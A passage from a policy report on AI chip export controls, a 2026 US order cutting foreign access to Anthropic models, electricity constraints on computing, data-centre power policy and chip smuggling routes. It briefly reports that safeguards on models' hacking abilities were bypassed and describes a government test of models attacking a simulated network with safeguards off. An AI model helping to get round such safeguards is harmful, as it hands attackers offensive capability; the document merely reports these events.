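| Country | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | May 2025 to November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No licence, with certification | No licence | No licence |
| Poland | Licence for large orders, under a cap | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysia | Licence for large orders, under a cap | No licence | Licence |
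| UAE | Licence for large orders, under a cap | Licence | Licence |

Chinese companies' subsidiaries still need a licence in all four countries, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May.

BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion of the new rule with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. A country can therefore lose access to chips because it polices companies on its territory poorly, even if its government has no military ties to China.

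The rule came out as Trump left for a summit with President Xi Jinping in China. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. It also says the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. The United States therefore changed the five countries' status partly for reasons that had little to do with them.

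### The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

A country without advanced chips can still use American AI over the internet, but the US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off this access too. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its two strongest models, Mythos and Fable. The order covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

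Reports suggested that someone had bypassed the safeguards that kept users from the models' hacking abilities. On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable resumed on 1 July, with stricter safeguards.

Legal commentators said this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against access to a running model. The order was also in tension with BIS's older view that remote use of American software is generally not an export. Allies received no exemption at first and no published criteria. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

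Refusing to license chips works much more slowly than a model order. It stops a country from adding chips, but those already in its data centres keep running. A model order can halt work the same day, and some businesses that had built the models into their operations had to stop in the middle of tasks. Losing the models also affects security, because defenders increasingly use the same models as attackers to find weaknesses in software.

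Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without a frontier developer can control only part of their AI supply. They think many countries can run models at home and control data and deployment, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They recommend combining protections, including negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models that anyone can download, shared regional computing and better basic cybersecurity.

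### Options for middle powers

The UAE has chosen to align with the United States. It gave up Chinese suppliers and promised investment, and in return it has approvals for more advanced chips than it could get elsewhere. This suits a rich country with something to offer, but the approvals depend on one government's goodwill. The terms for the UAE went from a published cap to a private negotiation within four months, and a later administration could change them again.

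Malaysia has tried to work with both the United States and China. It hosts American cloud companies as well as clusters of Nvidia chips for Chinese tenants such as ByteDance. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would also deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but withdrew the remarks a day later. BIS had just issued guidance on the risks of using Ascend chips, which made them a harder choice for anyone who also wanted American ones. The November 2026 rule makes Malaysia's strategy harder to sustain by requiring licences for Malaysian buyers and restricting their Chinese tenants. Malaysia gained a lot of business from dealing with both countries while Washington allowed it, but had little power to preserve that arrangement.

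A country can also build its own capability. By late 2025, India's government had gathered about 38,000 GPUs for subsidised use by local developers. Such a programme can run open-weight models and train smaller ones for local languages, and no foreign official can order the service to end. But it still relies on imported chips, and it falls behind quickly if its budget stays flat, because the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, a budget that covers the full cost of a frontier model today would cover about 2% to 13% of the cost of one in three years.

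Most middle powers would probably do best to buy American chips while they can, own enough of them to run essential services, and keep an open-weight model ready as a substitute. They would have weaker models in an emergency, but this approach would protect them from the sudden loss that Anthropic's customers suffered.

### Whether conditions push buyers towards China

Supporters of generous exports argue that selling chips to a country aligns it more closely with the United States. A country that builds its data centres around Nvidia chips trains its engineers on Nvidia's software and needs American suppliers for each upgrade, which gives Washington influence that it would not have over a Huawei customer. G42's break with Chinese suppliers is good evidence for this. But it is also evidence for attaching conditions to exports, since G42 made the break because its access to chips was uncertain,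 and unconditional sales would have given it less reason to do so.

Critics of restrictions reply that conditions drive buyers to China, but so far China has had few chips to sell them. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand without completing a sale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. If Huawei exported a tenth of that, its foreign customers together would receive about as much computing power as the single cluster ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia.

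The threat is more credible for models. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, and a foreign user who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington decides. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a serious substitute for some purposes but trails the best American models. In a joint test by British and American government institutes, it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times with their outer safeguards switched off. However, Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing the weights of later versions. A country can run Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, so a move to Chinese models need not reduce American chip sales.

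The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite its alliance with Washington, Europe responded by building its own system, Galileo, which did not offer its first services until 2016. If chip buyers respond in the same way, the United States could keep most of its customers for years after they had decided to leave, and would see little sign of that decision in its sales figures.

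## How electricity limits the computing power a country can run

A country that has bought or made AI chips still has to power them. Foreign governments cannot easily withhold electricity, because each country's supply depends mostly on its own power stations and lines. China has plenty of spare electricity and too few chips. The United States has far more chips, but its grid is slow to connect new data centres. Some technology executives therefore expect power to give China a major advantage in AI. Whether they are right depends on whether chips or electricity run short first.

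### From megawatts to chips

Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system of 72 linked Blackwell chips, draws about 1,200 watts at full load. Epoch AI estimates three overheads on top of that:

- The rest of the server, including ordinary processors and the links between chips, multiplies the power by 1.53.
- Switches and management computers outside the servers multiply it by 1.14.
- Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4.

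1,200 × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2,930 watts

One gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can therefore run about 340,000 of these GPUs. The GPUs use only 41% of the power. The factor of 1.4 applies at peak load, and the average over a year is lower. Peak load determines how large a grid connection the site needs.

More efficient buildings would add only limited computing power. If an operator cut the last factor from 1.4 to 1.1, a gigawatt would run 27% more chips. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that the large energy savings of the 2010s came partly from moving work out of inefficient server rooms and into modern cloud facilities, whereas AI developers start in modern facilities. Chips have more room for improvement. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, so a country with a fixed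 power supply can still gain computing power by replacing old chips.

### The efficiency of Nvidia and Huawei systems

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip. The speeds and system power in this table come from *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware). The figures per gigawatt include the same factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses for both systems.

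| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 180 quadrillion | 300 quadrillion |
| System power | 145 kW | 559 kW |
| System power with cooling and losses | 203 kW | 783 kW |
| Chips per gigawatt | 355,000 | 491,000 |
| H100e per gigawatt | about 900,000 | about 390,000 |

The CloudMatrix is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's system but draws 3.9 times as much power, so it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), the original source of the comparison, now gives slightly higher figures of 4.1 times the power and 2.5 times the energy per operation. Huawei's disadvantage is smaller on memory, which matters for inference. By the figures in Tom's Hardware, its system needs 1.8 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same memory bandwidth.

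Both companies have since moved on to newer chips. Rhodium Group still used the ratio of 2.5 in August 2026 and assumed it would roughly hold through 2030, but the gap may well grow. If Nvidia's efficiency improved by 40% a year for two years while Huawei's stayed the same, a ratio of 2.3 would become 4.5. Huawei will improve too, but it plans to get most of its extra speed by putting more silicon in each package, which also raises power consumption.

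Poor efficiency is a bigger handicap for Huawei abroad than at home. Rhodium expects data centres with Chinese chips to struggle to compete in countries where power is scarce.

### When a country is short of chips

Electricity limits a country's computing power when the country has more chips than it can power, but if it could power more chips than it has, the shortage is of chips.

China is short of chips. All the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, about 880,000 H100e, would need about 2.3 GW at the CloudMatrix's efficiency. China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to official figures in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). Even in the optimistic scenario in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, that year's chips would need 31 to 46 GW.

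Nvidia's expected 2026 output, equivalent to 23 million H100s, would draw about 26 GW at the GB200's efficiency, though newer chips should reduce that somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW. Nvidia's customers, many of them in the United States, therefore have to find nearly as much power for one year's chips as the industry needed for all earlier ones.

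Extra power can compensate for inefficient chips only if a country has enough of them. Suppose a rival's data centres draw *W* gigawatts, and a country's own chips use *g* times as much energy per operation. To match the rival's computing power, the country needs this much more electricity than the rival:

*Extra power* = (*g* − 1) × *W*

| Energy per operation, relative to the rival | Power needed to match 10 GW | Extra power |
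|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 23 GW | 13 GW |
| 2.5 times | 25 GW | 15 GW |
| 4.5 times | 45 GW | 35 GW |

China could probably supply any of these amounts of power. But matching 10 GW of GB200 systems would take about 11 million Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 430,000 of them in 2026. Even counting all its AI chips, Huawei would need about ten years at its 2026 rate to match that computing power, and more power stations would not shorten that time. Spare power helps a little, because China can keep running old, inefficient chips that a country short of power would replace.

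### Electricity prices and connection dates

The price of electricity matters much less than its availability. Epoch AI modelled the costs of an American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment. The site pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, uses 71% of its capacity on average and needs 14% more power for cooling and losses:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

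The whole site costs $8.5 billion a year when the hardware's purchase price is spread over its working life, and electricity makes up about 7% of that. Electricity costs about $1,200 a year for each GPU and its share of the system. The hardware for ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia costs about $69,000 per GPU, nearly 60 times that annual electricity cost.

For the same reason, Huawei's customers can tolerate inefficient chips. Tom's Hardware gives a 2025 electricity price of $56 per megawatt-hour for some Chinese regions, about a third less than the price at the American site. At that price, powering a CloudMatrix costs about 1.5 times as much per operation as powering Nvidia's system at the American price. The difference would add only a few per cent to the total cost of a site like the one in Epoch AI's model.

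A month's delay costs the owner of the American site more than a year's electricity. If the owner has bought the chips but cannot switch them on, costs other than electricity continue at about $660 million a month, and leaving the site idle would save little of that. The owner could therefore pay twice the usual price for power all year and still save money if this brought the site into service a month earlier. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price.

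### Generating capacity in China and the United States

The 543 GW that China added in 2025 is nameplate capacity, the most that the new plants can produce at once. Much of it is solar and wind, which produce far less than that on average. If the new plants averaged 20% of capacity, they would supply about 109 GW, still more than three times what the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025.

China could also get more electricity from its coal plants, most of which run well under half the time. It has recently added roughly 100 GW of coal capacity a year. Rhodium calculates that China will have enough electricity in 2030 for 280 GW of data centres with American hardware, more than double the US figure. With Chinese hardware, the same electricity would provide as much computing power as 110 GW of American data centres, still enough to match the United States.

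Rhodium counts only electricity available at $80 per megawatt-hour or less. Chip owners could afford much more, so the calculation may leave out power that American data centre operators would buy.

The research firm BloombergNEF expects China to add more than 3,400 GW of generating capacity over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States. The implied US figure, a little under 600 GW, would be plenty for AI if the new plants were in the right places and no other users needed the power. But Energy Connects reports that American electricity demand has begun to surge after about two decades of little growth. BloombergNEF expects data centres to account for 38% of the growth in US demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 6% in China, where factories and electric vehicles add much more to demand.

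### Grid queues and equipment shortages

According to Works in Progress, the main problem in the United States is connecting data centres to power, and there is no general shortage of energy. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, new sites wait up to seven years for electricity.

New power stations also have to queue for a grid connection. *The Mirror Scarcity*, a University of Washington paper, reports that in 2008 a new power station in PJM, the grid that serves Northern Virginia, took less than two years from applying for a connection to starting commercial operation. By 2025, it took more than eight. A recent PJM auction, in which generators commit to having capacity available in future years, fell 6 GW short of the grid's reliability target, even though the price reached the permitted maximum. It was PJM's first such shortfall. Morgan Stanley forecasts that the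 United States will be 47 GW short of power by 2028, after counting gas turbines at data centres and reopened nuclear plants.

Developers also have to wait for equipment. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on work by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Manufacturers are cautious about building factories because demand could fall before they pay for themselves. Developers have proposed 70 GW of generators at data centres, which would let them avoid the grid queue, but only 5.6 GW is under construction. The IEA warns that on-site power is less reliable and more expensive, partly because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators.

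### The IEA's November 2026 projection

In November 2026, the IEA projected that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is an average of about 114 GW, and roughly twice the 485 terawatt-hours they used in 2025. Earlier in the year, the agency had projected 950 terawatt-hours, including 465 for AI-focused data centres, according to Enlit.

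These totals already allow for shortages. Despite surging investment, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) kept its central projection close to the previous year's because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply. Developers want to build much more. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports the IEA's finding that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, about as much as the United Kingdom's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than total peak demand there today.

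### Whether power gives China the lead

In January 2026, Elon Musk predicted that "very soon", perhaps that year, companies would produce more chips than they could turn on, except in China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has also called energy a Chinese advantage. Goldman Sachs expects China's spare power capacity in 2030 to be more than three times the electricity demand of all the world's data centres. *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (May 2026), a research note from the bank MUFG, judged that energy had replaced chips as the tighter constraint on AI's expansion.

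In the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) thinks the United States will probably find enough power for its AI data centres, which could need 100 GW by 2030. Anyone who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the electricity too. For example, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days.

Data centres could also use the existing grid better. Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. According to Ostrovsky's figures, the American grid could supply another 76 GW to data centres that partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of about 22 hours of full shutdown. For the 1 GW site in Epoch AI's model, this would waste about $21 million worth of capacity, far less than a month's delay would cost.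 A Duke University study described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* also found that the existing system has room for many more data centres.

This argument is convincing on cost but less so on speed. One buyer can outbid others for a turbine, but the industry as a whole cannot get turbines faster by bidding more, because manufacturers have sold years of output in advance. Flexible operation needs no new turbines, but it needs new technology and the cooperation of utilities. Ostrovsky acknowledges that data centres would already be doing it if it were easy. A very large training run could need 10 GW by 2030, while the largest American power plant can produce about 7 GW. Developers would probably spread such runs over several linked data centres.

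Power shortages are likely to delay some American data centres and make others more expensive, but China still lacks the chips to overtake the United States. A shortage of memory chips also limits how much computing power the United States can add, even if data centres connect to the grid faster.

China's electricity would matter much more if the country could get more chips. A million Nvidia H200s, at 700 watts each and with the same overheads as above, would need about 1.7 GW, or 0.3% of the capacity that China added in 2025. David Fishman, a Shanghai-based energy consultant quoted by Energy Connects, calls grid connection for new data centres "a non-issue in China". If Washington allowed large exports or smugglers brought in more chips, Chinese companies could start using them quickly.

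## How governments ration and subsidise electricity for data centres

Energy policy mostly affects computing power at home, unlike an export ban, which limits what another country can buy. A government raises or lowers the computing power its own companies can run, and decides which companies can run it, by offering or refusing data centres cheap power, grid connections and permits. China has surplus electricity, so its officials mainly use it to influence which chips companies buy and where they build. Grid capacity is scarce in Singapore, Ireland and parts of the United States, so officials there ration it.

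### Discounts for data centres with Chinese chips

Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, three inland regions with many data centres, have offered to cut large data centres' electricity bills by up to half if they run on Chinese chips. Sites with Nvidia or other foreign chips do not qualify, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips*. After Beijing banned Nvidia purchases, technology companies had complained to regulators that Chinese chips were raising their power bills. These details come from a single *Financial Times* report of November 2025, which cited unnamed people, so the exact terms are uncertain.

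Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* says that the switch from Nvidia's H20 raised power use by 30 to 50%. If a chip needs *g* times as much energy for the same work, the discount that cancels the extra cost is

*s* = 1 − 1 / *g*

This gives a discount of 23% for a chip that needs 1.3 times as much energy and 33% for one that needs 1.5 times as much. A 50% discount therefore more than compensates a company for giving up the H20. It does not quite cover the gap between Huawei's CloudMatrix and Nvidia's GB200 system, where *g* is about 2.3 and the discount would have to be 57%.

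The discount is small compared with the price of the chips. Each Ascend 910C in a CloudMatrix, with its share of the rest of the system, draws about 1.456 kW. Under the same assumptions about usage and cooling as in Epoch AI's model of an American site, its yearly consumption is:

1.456 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 10,300 kWh

Tom's Hardware puts the discounted price at about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. If that is half the normal price, the company saves 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $580 per chip each year. Press reports in 2025 priced a CloudMatrix at around $8 million, or about $21,000 per chip. The discount is therefore worth about 3% of the purchase price each year, or 14% over five years. If 5.6 cents was already the normal price, as the figure for some Chinese regions in the previous section suggests, the discount is worth half as much. A company could choose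 between two similar chips based on a subsidy of this size, but it would not accept a much worse chip to get it.

Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) cites industry estimates that electricity makes up 60 to 70% of data centres' operating costs. In Epoch AI's model, electricity makes up about 7% of total costs. The figures are compatible if the operating costs exclude chip purchases.

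The local governments hope to attract investment by paying for the discounts and for cash grants reportedly large enough to run a data centre for about a year. A note by the research firm Trivium China, *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025), describes the policy as a way for Beijing to exploit its cheap and abundant power. The discounts help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers keep their customers while their products are still inefficient.

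### "East Data, West Compute"

In 2022, Beijing launched a plan called "East Data, West Compute" to move data centres from the crowded east coast to inland regions with more land, wind and sunshine. It designated eight national computing hubs with ten clusters of data centres. Officials later set targets for the hubs to provide more than 60% of the country's new computing power and for new data centres to use more than 80% green electricity, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Plan to Accelerate National Computing Power Network Development* (2024).

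One of the clusters is in Zhongwei, a desert city in Ningxia where, Xinhua reports, outside air can cool the servers for eight to ten months a year. In May 2026, a China Mobile data centre there began drawing electricity directly from a 500-megawatt solar farm, and a 1.5-gigawatt wind farm is to supply power at night. The operator expects the two projects to cover the cluster's current and planned demand of 2.29 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average of about 260 megawatts, enough for roughly 220,000 Ascend 910Cs on the assumptions above, about half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

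The plan also gives wind and solar farms more customers. Western regions often switch off turbines and panels because the grid cannot use all their output. Ma (2026) points out in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the largest clusters are in the regions that waste the most renewable power. China's national energy plan of June 2026 treats computing as electricity demand that officials should plan for and calls for direct lines from wind and solar farms to data centres. The planners expect computing to use about 6% of China's electricity by 2030, up from 1.6% in 2025, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site.

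Results have been mixed. The Strategist, a site run by an Australian think tank, reports that some western data centres use only 20 to 30% of their capacity. It attributes this to a lack of skilled workers and local customers, and to the delay in serving users in the east. For AI services, delay seems the weakest explanation. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a data centre 2,000 kilometres away adds at least 20 milliseconds to a round trip. Real networks are slower, but few users would notice such a delay when a chatbot takes several seconds to write its answer. Delay matters more for payments, games and other services that need an immediate response.

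The Chinese government still uses central planning. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres, built mostly with Chinese chips. But a spokesperson for China's planning agency said the same month that market forces would play a decisive role in the network's development (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*).

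Local governments in China take much of the financial risk. Towns and counties compete for data centres, and *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that some experts fear overbuilding. One small coastal town in Guangdong plans a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park. Guizhou, one of the regions that offer half-price power, is among China's most indebted provinces. Its economy grew an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country, according to researchers quoted in The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026).

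### Singapore's competitions for capacity

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were straining its energy supply and land. It later lifted the moratorium and began awarding capacity by competition. The first competition divided 80 megawatts among four bidders, including Microsoft and a consortium with ByteDance. *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (Koh, 2026) reports that the second, in August 2026, gave 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, which beat more than 16 other proposals.

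Two government agencies choose the winners, and they do not simply sell capacity to the highest bidder. Singapore Economic Development Board's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) sets out what bidders had to offer:

- The whole site may use at most 1.25 times as much energy as its computing equipment.
- At least half of the energy must come from approved green sources, such as biomethane or low-carbon hydrogen.
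- The bidder must contribute to the wider economy, for example through research or training.

At that efficiency, 200 megawatts could run about 80,000 Blackwell GPUs. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would need nearly half that much power. Companies that don't win an allocation can build across the border in Malaysia, so the limit moves some computing abroad without preventing it. Those that do win must buy green fuels, which usually cost more than natural gas, and will probably pass some of that cost on to their customers. An allocation of power also doesn't guarantee access to chips, because a Singaporean company has needed a US licence for advanced chips since November 2026.

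In October 2026, Singapore's parliament also passed a law requiring a licence to operate any data centre with a computing load of 3 megawatts or more, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* (2026). The law will give the government some control over data centres that never entered a competition.

### Ireland's power generation requirements

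Data centres used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 21% in 2023, and they accounted for 85% of the growth in demand, according to the *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* by the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the national energy regulator. In 2021, the CRU told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said it did not want a moratorium, but the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one in practice, according to *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, a note by the law firm William Fry.

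A new policy in December 2025 reopened Ireland's grid to data centres that bring their own power supply. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), another law firm's summary, describes the main requirements. A data centre with a connection of 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts) or more must provide nearby generators or storage that can match its maximum draw from the grid, and it cannot run at full power until they are working. Data centres of 1 megavolt-ampere or more must also match at least 80% of their yearly consumption with new renewable generation in Ireland within six years of switching on. Grid operators can still refuse a connection in a congested area and can reduce a site's connection if its generators prove unreliable.

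Meeting these duties can cost a developer less than waiting for a grid connection. If generators cost $2 million per megawatt, a 1 GW site would need $2 billion worth, about as much as the American site in Epoch AI's model costs over three months. An owner who would otherwise wait years for a connection should accept the duties, although gas turbines also have long delivery times.

Gas may become the next bottleneck. Ireland's energy regulator found that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes and warned that supplies could fall short in extreme cold, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). The newspaper also reported that data centres would get cheaper gas if they accepted interruptions. Three weeks later, the regulator ruled out reduced prices (Ní Aodha, *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator*,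 2026).

### Permits, connections and local votes in the United States

No single authority allocates power to data centres in the United States. The federal government controls its own land and many environmental reviews, while states, utilities and regional grid operators control most grid connections.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for AI data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and to make federal land available for them. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Faster permits help with only part of the delay. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) cites the IEA's estimates that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years.

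Connection rules can also reward data centres that put less strain on the grid. In October 2025, the US energy secretary proposed national rules for connecting customers that need more than 20 megawatts. Data centres that agreed to reduce their consumption on request, or that brought their own power plants, would get faster decisions. Texas had passed a law that June requiring new customers of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, and be able to cut their consumption in an emergency.

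To reduce the financial risk to other customers, Ohio's regulator introduced a minimum charge for new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio. Since July 2025, they have had to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The utility's list of proposed data centres then shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the earlier requests were probably speculative, so requiring these payments can free up capacity for developers who are ready to build.

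Local voters can still block a site that Washington wants. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, with its only win in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures restrict construction, and opponents of data centres cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Developers refused in one county often move to another, so these votes alone will not reduce national capacity by much. The delay can be expensive, however, and fewer places may accept data centres if such votes spread. Chinese developers face less of this risk, because local officials want data centres and the government tightly controls dissent.

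### Household bills

Critics of data centres argue that households pay for power lines and power stations that serve technology companies. Utilities spread many fixed costs over all their customers, so the effect on household bills depends on whether a data centre adds more to the utility's costs or to its sales.

Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $5 billion a year and sells 100 terawatt-hours, so customers pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour towards fixed costs. New data centres then buy another 20 terawatt-hours a year. If they need new equipment costing $0.5 billion a year, the charge falls to about 4.6 cents. If the equipment costs $2 billion a year, the charge rises to about 5.8 cents. Data centres can therefore lower bills where the grid has spare capacity and raise them where it is full. A shortage of power stations also raises market prices for everyone, as in the PJM auction that reached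 its price cap.

Minimum payments like Ohio's protect households if a data centre uses less power than it promised, but they do not stop it from pushing up market prices. Ireland's generation requirement addresses prices more directly because it adds supply. Members of an Irish parliamentary committee asked the regulator whether it was fair that households pay twice as much per unit of electricity as data centres. Ní Aodha reports that a commissioner encouraged customers to switch supplier where they could. Delivering small amounts of power to many homes costs more per unit, so the price difference does not prove that households subsidise data centres.

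### Emissions

In November 2026, Ireland's High Court began hearing a challenge from three environmental groups, which object that the new connection policy lets data centres rely on fossil fuels (The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026)). Ireland missed its target for the share of demand met by renewables, partly because growing data centre demand offset gains in generation, according to the Climate Change Advisory Council's *Annual Review 2026* (2026).

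The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026) reports that the regulator's lawyers denied any breach of climate law and argued that its primary role is to protect security of supply. Data centres must match 80% of their consumption with new renewables, which partly answers the climate objection. But they have six years to comply, and the rule counts consumption over a whole year, so a site can burn gas on windless nights and still meet the target.

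When the grid has a surplus, data centres in western China use wind and solar power that would otherwise go to waste. But their servers run day and night, so without enough storage they also increase demand for coal power when the sun and wind are weak.

### Energy measures against other countries

Existing trade restrictions on power equipment and fuel are mostly not meant to slow a rival's AI, but some could affect it. Yew and Wen quote Wen Yonggang, a data scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who says the United States does not make enough transformers and depends heavily on imports, including from China. A Chinese embargo on transformers would lengthen delays in connecting American data centres to the grid, although Mexico and South Korea are also major suppliers.

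China has come closer to restricting batteries. In October 2025, it announced export licence requirements for some high-performance lithium batteries and battery materials, then suspended them for a year before they took effect. For finished batteries, the requirement applied only to those storing at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, which exempted the cheaper type that most grid storage uses.

In January 2026, the United States raised one of its tariffs on Chinese lithium-ion batteries for uses other than electric vehicles from 7.5% to 25%. The increase protects American battery factories, but until they expand, it also makes it more expensive to store electricity for American data centres.

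In November 2024, Russia restricted exports of enriched uranium to the United States, which had banned most imports of Russian uranium earlier that year but allowed waivers until 2027. Russia had supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium for American reactors. Restrictions like this take effect slowly because reactors refuel only every 18 to 24 months. It would be hard to hurt China by restricting fuel, since it generates most of its electricity from coal and mines most of that coal itself. Singapore is much more exposed because it generates about 95% of its electricity from imported natural gas.

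A country with spare power can also offer to host data centres in exchange for chips, as the UAE has done. So far, the UAE has offered far more power than the chips approved by the United States would need. The 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 in November 2025 would use about 0.1 GW, or around 2% of the 5 GW planned for the Abu Dhabi campus.

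## Smuggling and diversion of restricted chips

China has enough electricity to run far more AI chips than its companies can make or lawfully import, so smugglers can readily find buyers there. Most known cases involve diversion, in which a company outside China buys chips, apparently for its own use, and someone then ships them to a Chinese customer without a US licence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that dealers inside China can sell the chips openly because Chinese law does not forbid it.

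### Routes into China

Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware, so it often does not deal directly with the final user. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two main smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, a cloud company acting as a front orders large quantities directly and passes some of them on to China.

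Several American court cases involve alleged shell buyers. Prosecutors accused four men of using a fake real estate business in Tampa, Florida, to send hundreds of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). In another case, the Justice Department alleges that three people named Thai companies as the buyers of servers meant for China, and that one of them ordered 750 servers in October 2023.

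The evidence is firmer in the case of Hao Global, a Texas company, because its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, signed a plea agreement. He initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million, according to The Wire China. Lenovo said it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork, and the court documents do not indicate that it took part in the scheme. An order can be much larger than the number of chips actually smuggled, and Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of these chips as having reached China, about a quarter of the original order.

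Even governments struggle to trace chips that pass through several countries. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Prosecutors later put the transactions at $390 million. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said he did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia (Fortune, 2025).

### The Supermicro indictment

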